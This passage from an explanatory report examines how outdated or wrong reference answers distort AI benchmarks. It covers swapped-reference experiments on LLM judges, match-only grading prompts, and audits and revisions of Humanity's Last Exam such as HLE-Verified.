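Updates also make scores harder to compare. A model's FreshQA score means little without the date of the version used, and Vu and colleagues ask researchers to use the latest version soon after its release. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends running models on both a fixed set of old questions and a set of new ones, and reporting the results separately, because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones.

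A question copied into another test also stops receiving updates. Hu and colleagues collected 144 questions about fast-changing facts from FreshQA and two other tests and kept the original references. They then checked the references for answers from two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had been marked wrong. Of the annotation errors they found, 76 per cent were reference answers that had changed, and another 10 per cent were answers that the source pages no longer supported.

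### Choosing facts that don't change

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions built by OpenAI, avoids updates by asking only about facts that should stay the same (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For example, a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Writers couldn't add "as of 2023" instead, because the researchers thought that would make questions contrived. A second person answered each question without seeing the reference answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second person thought the answer might change.

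A reference answer can be unreliable even when the fact behind it does not change. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8 per cent turned out to have real problems, such as ambiguous wording, conflicting sources or more than one correct answer.

*SimpleQA Verified*, the 2025 revision by Google researchers, suggests that the problem may be larger. Most of the cuts from 4,326 questions to 1,000 were made to remove near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian towns were founded), balance the topics and respect websites' restrictions on AI companies, not to remove errors. But when the researchers checked the 1,218 questions that remained at one stage, they removed 145, or 12 per cent, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

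The 12 per cent figure can't be applied to the original SimpleQA as a whole, because the researchers had earlier favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a question with a bad reference is especially likely to pass that filter. Any test maker who selects for difficulty this way risks collecting bad references.

The permitted ranges in the numeric references also keep the judge from rejecting some correct answers. The original reference for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and the judge had rejected an answer of 2,111,532. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 during these corrections, then fell to 55.6 when the researchers dropped some of the easiest questions.

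Researchers can filter old tests in a similar way. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small model to recognise questions whose answers change. It flagged 18 per cent of a sample from Natural Questions and 6 per cent of one from TriviaQA, roughly two to three times the shares that Jiang and colleagues found. The two studies used different classifiers, and the boundary between fixed and changeable answers is hard to draw. Pletenev and colleagues' model, for example, classified the number of works by Stephen King as fixed and the area of Liechtenstein as changeable.

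Their examples also show how quickly a corrected answer can become outdated. When the question is which city will host the next Winter Olympics, they list Beijing as the old reference and Milan as the answer in 2025. The Milan games took place in February 2026, so that answer is now outdated too.

Using only questions with stable answers makes a test narrower. SimpleQA measures how many obscure facts a model remembers, but not whether it knows who is in office today. It is also of little use for testing models that can search the web, because they score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. Those scores are some evidence that the remaining references are sound, though the researchers had used models with web search to help check them.

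## Swapped reference answers: does the judge follow the reference or its own knowledge?

An outdated reference only does harm if the judge follows it. A judge that has learned that India overtook China might accept "India" even though the reference is "China". But if a maintainer updates a reference after the judge's training ended, the judge may reject the new answer because it learned the old one. GPT-4o overruled several wrong references in the finance test, but that test wasn't designed to measure how often judges do so.

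*Judging Against the Reference*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Seoul National University and LG AI Research, tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with false ones and checking whether each judge still graded by the reference in its prompt.

### Four pairings for one question

One of the questions is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The true reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the false one is Bing Russell, an American actor. GPT-4o wrote a candidate answer to fit each reference, and the judges graded both answers against both references:

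| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict if the judge follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the last column, calculated separately for true and false references. A judge that always follows the reference scores 100 per cent with both, while one that grades only by its own knowledge of the book scores 100 per cent with the true reference and 0 with the false one.

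The researchers took about 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA. In a random swap, such as the one above, the false reference is another answer of the same kind from the same dataset, so a person replaces a person and a number replaces a number. The main prompt was the one OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA.

### Accuracy before and after the swap

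With the true references, every judge in the random-swap test scored above 92 per cent. With the false ones, most did far worse, especially on science questions. The last two columns show what the judges accepted when the reference was false:

| Judge (science questions, %) | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | True answers accepted | Matching false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
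| Always follows the reference | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 8.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 25.4 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 57.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 76.9 | 47.1 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8 per cent because it rejected about 86 per cent of both kinds of answer, not because it was guessing. It mostly rejected true answers that didn't match the reference, like "Shere Khan", and false answers that did, like "Bing Russell". In effect, it required an answer both to be true and to match the reference. The small Qwen3 4B accepted most answers of both kinds, as if either condition were enough. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored well below 50 per cent, so they came closest to grading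 by their own knowledge.

The paper treats all of this as failure to follow the reference, but the effects on a real test would differ. If a reference is wrong, a judge like GPT-4o still rejects most correct answers. The only benefit is that it also rejects answers that repeat the reference's mistake. Qwen3 4B would accept most correct answers, but also nearly every answer that repeats the mistake.

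### Plausible mistakes, famous names and changing facts

Few real references are as absurd as Bing Russell, so the researchers also had GPT-5 write plausible false references, and kept only those that all 13 judges had identified as wrong. In one, Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 99.1 to 77.1 per cent with plausible swaps, a much smaller drop than with random ones. On Natural Questions, the 13 judges scored between 78 and 98 per cent with plausible false references.

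These figures are probably a better guide to real tests, where a wrong reference usually comes from a slip, a misreading or an outdated fact. They suggest that most judges will follow such a reference most of the time. The finance test is consistent with this, since references with one altered step misled judges far more than references for a different question.

The judges were more likely to ignore a swapped reference when it named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it named someone obscure. The researchers took the substitute names from the 50 most-viewed and 50 least-viewed people on Wikipedia among those in PopQA. The paper attributes the difference to the judges' greater knowledge of famous people, which makes the conflict with the reference stronger.

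On FreshQA, accuracy dropped less for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. This helps if a maintainer has just updated the reference and the judge's knowledge is old. But it also means judges are least likely to overrule references on the questions where references go out of date fastest.

In a further test, the researchers took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore compare an answer with a reference, and their failures usually came from a conflict between the reference and what they had learned. Some of these "false" references may have been correct, though. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original reference was "separationism".

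### Why reasoning first made GPT-4o worse

The researchers tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell when a false reference replaced the true one:

| Prompt | Science, random | Science, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| "Use only the reference" | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
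| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason several times and take a majority | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Explicitly telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge helped, but not enough. Having GPT-4o reason before grading made it follow plausible false references more often on all four datasets. When references were swapped at random, reasoning first made results much worse on science questions, slightly worse on Natural Questions and FreshQA, and better on PopQA.

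To find out why, the researchers read 50 random-swap cases in which GPT-4o had given the right verdict under the standard prompt and the wrong one after reasoning. In all 50, the written reasoning appealed to outside knowledge. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate answer repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate answer incorrect. The verdict depended on the reasoning GPT-4o had just written, just as GPT-4's verdicts in 2023 depended on the candidates' faulty derivations. A judge is less likely to object to a plausible reference, so it can use its reasoning to compare the candidate answer with the reference. The researchers read only cases where reasoning had made the verdict wrong, so the sample shows how this happens but not how often.

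### Larger and newer judges

The paper concludes that greater model capacity doesn't fix the problem, and calls it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Its evidence on size supports the first, narrower claim. On science questions with random swaps, Qwen 2.5 lost 42 points with 7 billion parameters, 49 with 32 billion and 58 with 72 billion.

The wider claim doesn't fit the paper's results. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in each of the eight combinations of dataset and swap. On science questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, although reasoning training helped the 4B model much less. This doesn't contradict the result for GPT-4o, which wasn't trained to reason at length and was limited to five bullet points here.

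Related tests suggest that newer judges may follow supplied material too readily. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. The judges had to catch answers that cited a replaced document. They saw the title, date and abstract of both the old document and the new one. In some runs, they also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the replaced documents, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly read "in force".

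Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors from the texts alone, but only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without the record and 9 with it. In most of the missed cases, the judge accepted the answer without comment. A record isn't a reference answer, and the judges had to infer the replacement from two similar abstracts, which is much less obvious than an actor in place of a tiger. Still, the result is a reason not to treat GPT-5's tendency to follow the reference as purely good.

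*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found a similar problem with judges that grade how AI agents use software tools. In 1,322 cases, a judge with a reference sequence of steps was too generous, although it had scored the same work more accurately without the reference. In one typical justification, the judge called the sequence logical "given the reference".

Judges still sometimes overrule the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference named the actress who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer said the children have no names, and Gemini accepted it based on its own knowledge. The question is very ambiguous, and the verdict is an error only under the reference's reading of it.

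### When overruling raises accuracy

A judge that always follows the reference answers grades by the wrong ones too, but letting it overrule them brings back the errors they were there to prevent. Which approach does less harm depends only on the questions where the judge and the reference disagree.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The reference is right on 950 of them and the judge's own answer on 900:

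| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 870 | 80 |
| Reference wrong | 30 | 20 |

If the judge replaces every reference with its own answer, it corrects 30 references and spoils 80, so the number of right standards falls from 950 to 900. The 870 questions where both are right make no difference, and neither do the 20 where both are wrong. In general, overruling changes the number of right standards by

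(disagreements where the judge is right) − (disagreements where the reference is right)

A judge that is less accurate than the references overall can still improve on them if it overrules them selectively. Suppose it overrules a reference only when it is very confident, which happens on 25 of the 30 questions where it is right and the reference is wrong, and on 5 of the 80 where it is wrong and the reference is right. The number of questions graded against a correct answer then rises from 950 to 950 + 25 − 5 = 970.

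In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests by looking for questions where most of their ten models disagreed with the stored answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these questions. It found that the stored answer was wrong in 238 and right in 653, and it couldn't settle the other 107. Replacing the stored answers with the majority's would have corrected at most 238 and made 653 correct answers wrong.

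On the medical test MedCalc-Bench, by contrast, overruling the references would have helped, since physicians agreed with Gemini's new references far more often than with the originals. But Gemini got several attempts at a question and could run code, and few judges have both advantages when grading.

Han and colleagues found with their solar-cell questions that even a strong judge can lose a lot of accuracy when it relies on its own knowledge. A judge needs references less when it can work out the answers. On JudgeBench, whose questions depend more on reasoning, Subramanian found that Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right answer in 94.7 per cent of pairs without a reference.

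A judge that follows an incomplete reference can also score correct answers too low. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* looked at 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. Judges that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The paper recommends trusting a match with the reference, but looking for independent facts when the references don't settle an answer. This is safer than letting the judge overrule the reference from memory, but it only helps when the reference is incomplete. If the reference is false, the judge will still accept wrong answers that match it.

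### Telling the judge only to match

Many test makers want the judge to follow the reference, so their prompts tell it to compare the two answers and not to solve the problem. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well judges do this. Its prompt tells the judge to compare only the final results, treat answers as equal if one can be transformed into the other, and rely on the reference instead of verifying the answer itself.

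VerifyBench has 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect candidate answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Yan and colleagues also ran the judges without references, using a prompt that simply asked whether the answer was correct:

| Judge (accuracy, %) | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8 | 80.2 |
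| Llama 4 Scout | 90.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 |

Eleven of the 12 judges in this comparison did worse without the reference, by 6 to 19 points. The exception was a tiny model that scored below 50 per cent either way. Qwen3 1.7B with references slightly outperformed Qwen3 235B without them, although the larger model has well over 100 times as many parameters.

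Matching can still be difficult. Common mistakes include rejecting a formula because it isn't simplified, or a list because its values are in a different order. For a harder version of the test, Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 candidate answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored 72.6 per cent on this version, hardly better than the 70.9 per cent it would have got by rejecting every answer. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9 per cent.

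The same judges can supply rewards for training. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems using rewards from several judges. Judges that were better at matching answers to references produced larger gains, and a poor one could leave the model worse than before.

These results support match-only prompts when the references are correct. They don't show what happens when a reference is wrong, because the annotators saw the same references as the judges. If a judge overruled a wrong reference, VerifyBench would probably count that as a mistake.

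Match-only grading makes wrong references easier to repair. If the judge follows a wrong reference every time, it treats all candidate models alike, and correcting that one reference fixes all their scores. If the judge sometimes uses its own knowledge instead, the errors also depend on the judge, the prompt and how famous the names are.

### Letting the judge flag a doubtful reference

A judge can report whether the candidate answer matches the reference and, separately, whether the reference looks doubtful, so it doesn't have to choose between following the reference and overruling it. If the reference for the number of minutes in a week is 10,800 and the candidate answers 10,080, the judge would return "no match, reference doubtful". A person then checks the reference, corrects it if necessary, and regrades every model's answer to that question.

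The main prompt in the swap experiment had no such option. It allowed a third grade only for candidate answers that didn't attempt the question. GPT-4o may therefore have rejected some answers because it had no other way to report a problem.

Shah and colleagues tried adding the option after a reader raised this objection. Judges could now report that the record and the evidence disagreed, or that they couldn't confirm whether a document was current. In a separate run, the researchers left the option out and warned the judges that the record was incomplete. These are the results for the same 24 errors:

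| Judge | Caught, no record | Caught, faulty record | Caught, record with warning | Caught, record with conflict option | Conflict flagged instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The warning worked well for three of the four judges, but it also led to false reports. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of 48 valid documents as replaced, and Gemini wrongly reported 6. Each had made the same number of false reports when given no record, and none when given the record without the warning. The warning seems to have made them disregard the record instead of weighing it against the texts. Telling a judge that its references may be wrong could likewise make it disregard correct ones.

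The conflict option caused almost no false alarms, but only Gemini used it often. So adding a third verdict to the prompt isn't enough. A test maker also needs to plant some wrong references and check whether the judge flags them.

Another way to flag references is to compare the answers of several models, as Berriche and colleagues did. Their method flagged 1,140 of 48,662 questions (2.3 per cent), and about one in four of those checked had a wrong reference answer. That is far too unreliable for overruling references, but quite good for deciding which ones a person should read, since checking a false flag takes only a few minutes, whereas wrongly overruling a reference puts an error into the test.

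The person who reviews a flag also has to work out what went wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process in which people sort disagreements between judges and human labels by cause. They correct the human rater if the label is wrong, revise the guidelines if the instructions are unclear, and improve the judge if it is at fault.

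A model that accurately identifies faulty questions may not be able to find wrong references. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a school maths test, along with the answer key and sample responses. It identified invalid questions with 98 per cent precision. But of the roughly 30 invalid questions that people found, only about one had a wrong key, while 93 per cent had grading problems, such as a program failing to recognise an equivalent answer.

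Flagging also depends on the judge being more accurate than the reference on that question. A judge is unlikely to flag a mistake it would make itself, so references written by the same model or a closely related one need a different checker.

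## Humanity's Last Exam: expert answers that did not survive checking

GPT-4 wrote the faulty references in MT-Bench and misread many of the patient notes on which the MedCalc-Bench references were based, but people wrote the references in Humanity's Last Exam. Most of these writers were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Two American organisations, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, released the exam in early 2025, when leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on popular older tests. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41 per cent of the questions are in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

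### Building the exam

The makers describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which appeared in *Nature*. Nearly 1,000 contributors sent in questions, each with an answer and a written solution. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The process had three stages:

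1. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model failed it. On a multiple-choice question one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions.
2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each question and suggested improvements.
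3. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. They kept some of them private, to detect models that had learned the public ones.

The reviewers checked mainly that a question was precise, difficult and within the guidelines. Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify the whole solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Few graduate-level problems can be checked that quickly, so the contributor was probably often the only person who had worked out the answer. Models had also attempted each question, and it qualified for the exam because their answers differed from the contributor's.

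For the published scores, OpenAI's o3-mini judged the answers using the match-only prompt described earlier, which describes the reference as "precise and unambiguous". The judge accepts small numerical differences and rejects any answer that is inconsistent or ambiguous, but it has no way to report that the reference looks wrong. GPT-4o judged the models' answers in the first stage. If it rejected a correct answer because the form was unfamiliar, the question counted as one that the answering model had failed.

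### How selecting for failure collects wrong references

Like the difficulty filter in SimpleQA Verified, the first-stage test selected for questions with wrong references as well as hard questions, and this effect can be large.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5 per cent) have wrong references. The models fail all 50, because their correct answers don't match the references. They also fail 190 (20 per cent) of the 950 sound questions. The exam keeps only the 240 questions the models failed, of which 50, or 21 per cent, have wrong references. The filtering alone has quadrupled the share of wrong references.

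In general, if e is the share of submissions with wrong references and s is the share of sound questions that the models fail, the share of wrong references among the questions kept is

e / (e + (1 − e)s)

If 5 per cent of the candidate questions have wrong reference answers, keeping only the questions that models fail raises that share. With weak models that fail 80 per cent of the sound questions, it rises to only 6 per cent. With strong models that fail 5 per cent of the sound questions, it rises to 51 per cent. So the better the models used for selection, the more carefully someone has to check the questions they fail.

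In the real exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19 per cent, went to review. If models fail every question with a wrong reference, wrong references are about five times as common among the questions that go to review as among all attempts. An initial error rate of 3 per cent, which would be respectable for difficult unpublished problems, would grow to 16 per cent. This estimate is rough because some attempts were presumably repeated tries at the same question, models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor, and reviewers will have caught some errors.

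Letting contributors revise their questions and try again probably made the problem worse. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the exam's makers encouraged contributors to change the question, for instance by adding more options. A change that accidentally made the question ambiguous would also have helped it pass.

### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. It noticed errors in the exam's biology and chemistry questions while testing its agents on them, and published an audit in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to check the reference answers against published research. It judged about 29 per cent of the answers wrong or misleading, and released a smaller set of questions that had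 passed its checks.

Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online discussion of the audit, quotes a question that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year. But its atoms last less than a thousandth of a second, so there was none on Earth for almost all of 2002. Chemists also expect it to be a fairly reactive solid at room temperature, not a noble gas. A model that answers "radon", the rarest naturally occurring noble gas, is marked wrong. Metacelsus suspects that contributors were writing trick questions instead of deep ones, as one would expect when only questions that every model gets wrong are eligible for a prize.

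Checking against the literature works well when a paper contradicts the reference, but a contributor may know something from the laboratory that nobody has published. The exam's makers raised this point in their reply. They had deliberately included questions based on hands-on research, and in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported an answer the others doubted. They also objected that some outside reviewers had looked for support for an open-ended answer when the task was to pick the most plausible option.

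### The makers' own estimates

The makers had run two audits before the release. Students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of questions, and they discussed any error they reported with the question's author and the organisers until all agreed. After the first audit the makers removed or revised questions of the kinds that had caused trouble, such as those that relied on rounded numbers. Their final estimate of what they call expert disagreement was 15.4 per cent. Each audit sampled 200 questions according to the *Nature* version and 300 according to the preprint, so the margin of error is four or five points either way.

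In response to FutureHouse, "Humanity's Last Exam" reports a new review of its biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18 per cent. Counting every question to which at least one reviewer objected raised the rate to 25 per cent, not far from FutureHouse's figure. Most of the gap therefore came from the rule for counting objections.

Neither rule is clearly right. A single reviewer may object out of ignorance, and the author can then explain. But authors have an interest in defending questions that earned them a prize or co-authorship of the paper, and reviewers from outside a narrow speciality may give in too easily.

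The makers also invited the public to report errors, checked reports with the question's author where necessary, and promised HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions. Researchers are meant to switch to it when models approach the highest score that the errors allow.

### HLE-Verified: keep, repair or leave open

In February 2026 a team from Alibaba, including members of the group that develops the Qwen models, released *HLE-Verified*, a revision of the whole exam done in two stages.

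In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each item's question, answer and solution were valid. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and a judge compared their answers with the reference. Alibaba's own reviewers then weighed this evidence. They kept an item unchanged only if they had positive reasons to believe its question and answer were sound, and 668 items met that standard.

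In the second stage, two outside teams separately repaired items that seemed fixable, working on the question first, then the solution, then the answer. They weren't allowed to change what an item was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised items.

Reviewers labelled the remaining 689 items uncertain. Some depend on non-standard assumptions, some divided the experts, and others needed knowledge the team didn't have. Each has a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. This is better than forcing a verdict, but the label depends on what the reviewers knew as much as on the question. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among engineering and humanities items that failed the first stage, reviewers marked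 roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers uncertain. A score on the 1,811 certified items is therefore a much weaker measure of performance in those subjects than the original exam was meant to be.

### How the scores changed

The team tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer had changed:

| Model (accuracy, %) | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
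|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The gains are mostly between 7 and 10 points on the whole exam and between 30 and 40 points on the changed items. The ranking hardly changes, but some of the gaps between models do. For example, GPT-5.2 was 7 points behind Gemini before the revision and 5 points behind afterwards.

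GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the items whose question or answer changed, so those items make up about 26 per cent (9.95 / 38.04) of the text-only questions. The gains of most other models give nearly the same figure. If questions with images are similar, the question or answer changed in about 650 of the 1,143 revised items. The others had only a new solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

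Wrong references had also distorted the exam's measurements of overconfidence. The exam asks models how confident they are, and its makers reported that most models gave wrong answers with high confidence. After the revision, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed items, so some of its apparent overconfidence was justified confidence in correct answers. On the whole exam, the error fell only from 45 to 36, which means much of the overconfidence was real.

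### One item before and after

One of the revised items is about speculative decoding, a way of making a language model write faster. A small draft model proposes the next word, and the larger target model accepts or rejects it. If the draft model gives a word the probability P<sub>draft</sub> and the target model gives it P<sub>target</sub>, the chance of acceptance is

r = min(1, P<sub>target</sub> / P<sub>draft</sub>)

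The question is what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both parts.

- Before: less than 1. The original solution explains that a graphics chip uses different routines for drafting and for checking, so that the two sets of probabilities differ slightly.
- After: exactly 1. The same model gives the same probabilities, so the ratio is always 1.

HLE-Verified calls the original answer a confusion of theory with engineering. In theory, 1 is certainly right, but the original answer is also true of real hardware. It looks like something a contributor learned by running the system, which is the kind of knowledge the exam's makers wanted to include. It seems fairer to call the question ambiguous than to call the answer wrong. Specifying either ideal arithmetic or a real chip would have removed the ambiguity.

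Other corrections are indisputable. One item asks for a formula in n for the dimension of a certain space of differential forms. The original formula did not match direct calculation for small n. A standard exact sequence gives the revised answer, (n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2.

### Did the revision follow the models?

Most models would presumably answer "exactly 1" to the speculative decoding question, because the formula is in every description of the method. If revisers tend to replace specialists' answers with the ones models usually give, the exam will gradually come to measure how well models agree with each other. Alibaba also has a commercial interest in how models score.

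The revision doesn't seem to favour Alibaba's models. Qwen3 Max gained 34.3 points on the changed items, about the middle of the range. But a bias towards AI answers in general would raise every developer's scores, so this comparison wouldn't reveal it.

As precautions, the team had people make the final decisions, did not count agreement among models as proof, and let models return an empty answer instead of guessing. But the prompt for the repair model included earlier models' answers to the same question, and the team used another prompt to have a model choose among three proposed repairs. The paper calls this procedure "multi-model consensus". It does not report the most useful number, which is how often the experts rejected the answer that most models preferred.

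The scores can't show whether the revised answers drifted towards model answers. Estimated from the gains, Grok 4.1's accuracy is about 24 per cent on the unchanged items and 43 per cent on the changed items after revision. GPT-5.2's is about 40 and 52 per cent. Drift would explain why the revised items are easier, but so would the way the exam selected its questions, because an easy question with a wrong reference passes the first stage and models can score well on it once someone corrects the reference. The unchanged items also include the uncertain ones, some of which must still have unsound references.

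An independent check is more informative. For *The Missing Primitive* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, experts reviewed 200 text-only problems from the kept and revised parts of HLE-Verified. They excluded 18 as ambiguous, impossible to verify or otherwise unsuitable, and found wrong references in 15 of the other 182 (8 per cent). Correcting these references changed the grades of 11 of the strongest model's answers, all from incorrect to correct. This is mildly reassuring, because if HLE-Verified had often copied the models' mistakes, some corrections should have changed grades from correct to incorrect. However, the experts may have been less likely to notice an error that the model shared, which would weaken this evidence.

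That problem affects any revision that starts from disagreements between models and references, because nobody has a reason to recheck a wrong reference when the models give the same answer. Corrections will therefore mostly raise scores, even if every correction is right.

Other revisers have limited the models' influence. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions whose writers decided what to correct. They changed four answers during the evaluation rounds, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of reading long documents, left about 95 references unchanged because nobody could prove them wrong, even though a capable system disagreed with them. Under that rule, "less than 1" would probably have stayed in the exam or moved to the uncertain group.

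A direct test would be to give a sample of the revised questions to specialists without showing them the old answers, the new answers or any model's attempts. Physicians did nearly this for MedCalc-Bench.

### Why the error rates differ

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed reliable physics questions for a study of how models check reasoning. They closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions that required several steps, and found 16 references that were incorrect or physically impossible. Experts have also re-graded the exam's physics questions for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

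| Audit | Questions | What counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam's makers | Sample of all subjects | Experts still disagree after discussion | 15.4 |
| Exam's makers | Biology, chemistry, health | Experts still disagree after discussion | 18 |
| Exam's makers | Biology, chemistry, health | At least one reviewer objects | 25 |
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | Wrong or misleading, given the literature | 29 |
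| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics, several steps | Reference incorrect or unphysical | 16 |
| *HLE-Verified* | All text-only questions | Question or answer changed | about 26 |
| *The Missing Primitive* | Items certified by HLE-Verified | Reference still wrong | 8 |

The error rate depends on the definition of an error as much as on the questions. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of the 90 physics questions in their main study because the questions were ill-posed, too loosely specified or open to more than one defensible answer. One needed a maximum number of loading cycles for a metal fatigue calculation. The reference used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. The researchers kept another 14 questions after correcting the references. The error rate is about 16 per cent if only wrong references count, and 28 per cent (25 of the 90) if the dropped questions count too.

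The same distinction probably explains much of the gap between the makers' 15.4 per cent and the 26 per cent that HLE-Verified changed. HLE-Verified's figure includes repairs to questions, some of which only fixed notation. The makers' figure leaves out objections that the author managed to answer, and HLE-Verified doesn't describe giving authors that chance. But the 26 per cent leaves out any unsound references among the uncertain items, and those that *The Missing Primitive* found among the certified ones.

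The revised items and the 689 uncertain ones together make up 73 per cent of the exam, but they should not all be counted as faulty, because reviewers accepted about half of the answers even among items that had failed the first stage.

It seems most defensible to estimate that 15 to 25 per cent of the reference answers in the exam as first released were wrong, and that a further few per cent of the questions were merely ambiguous. Other difficult tests have had similar trouble. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* reports that in 2026 the research group Epoch AI used AI to help review the 350 problems of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42 per cent of the test.

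## Six physics benchmarks re-graded by experts

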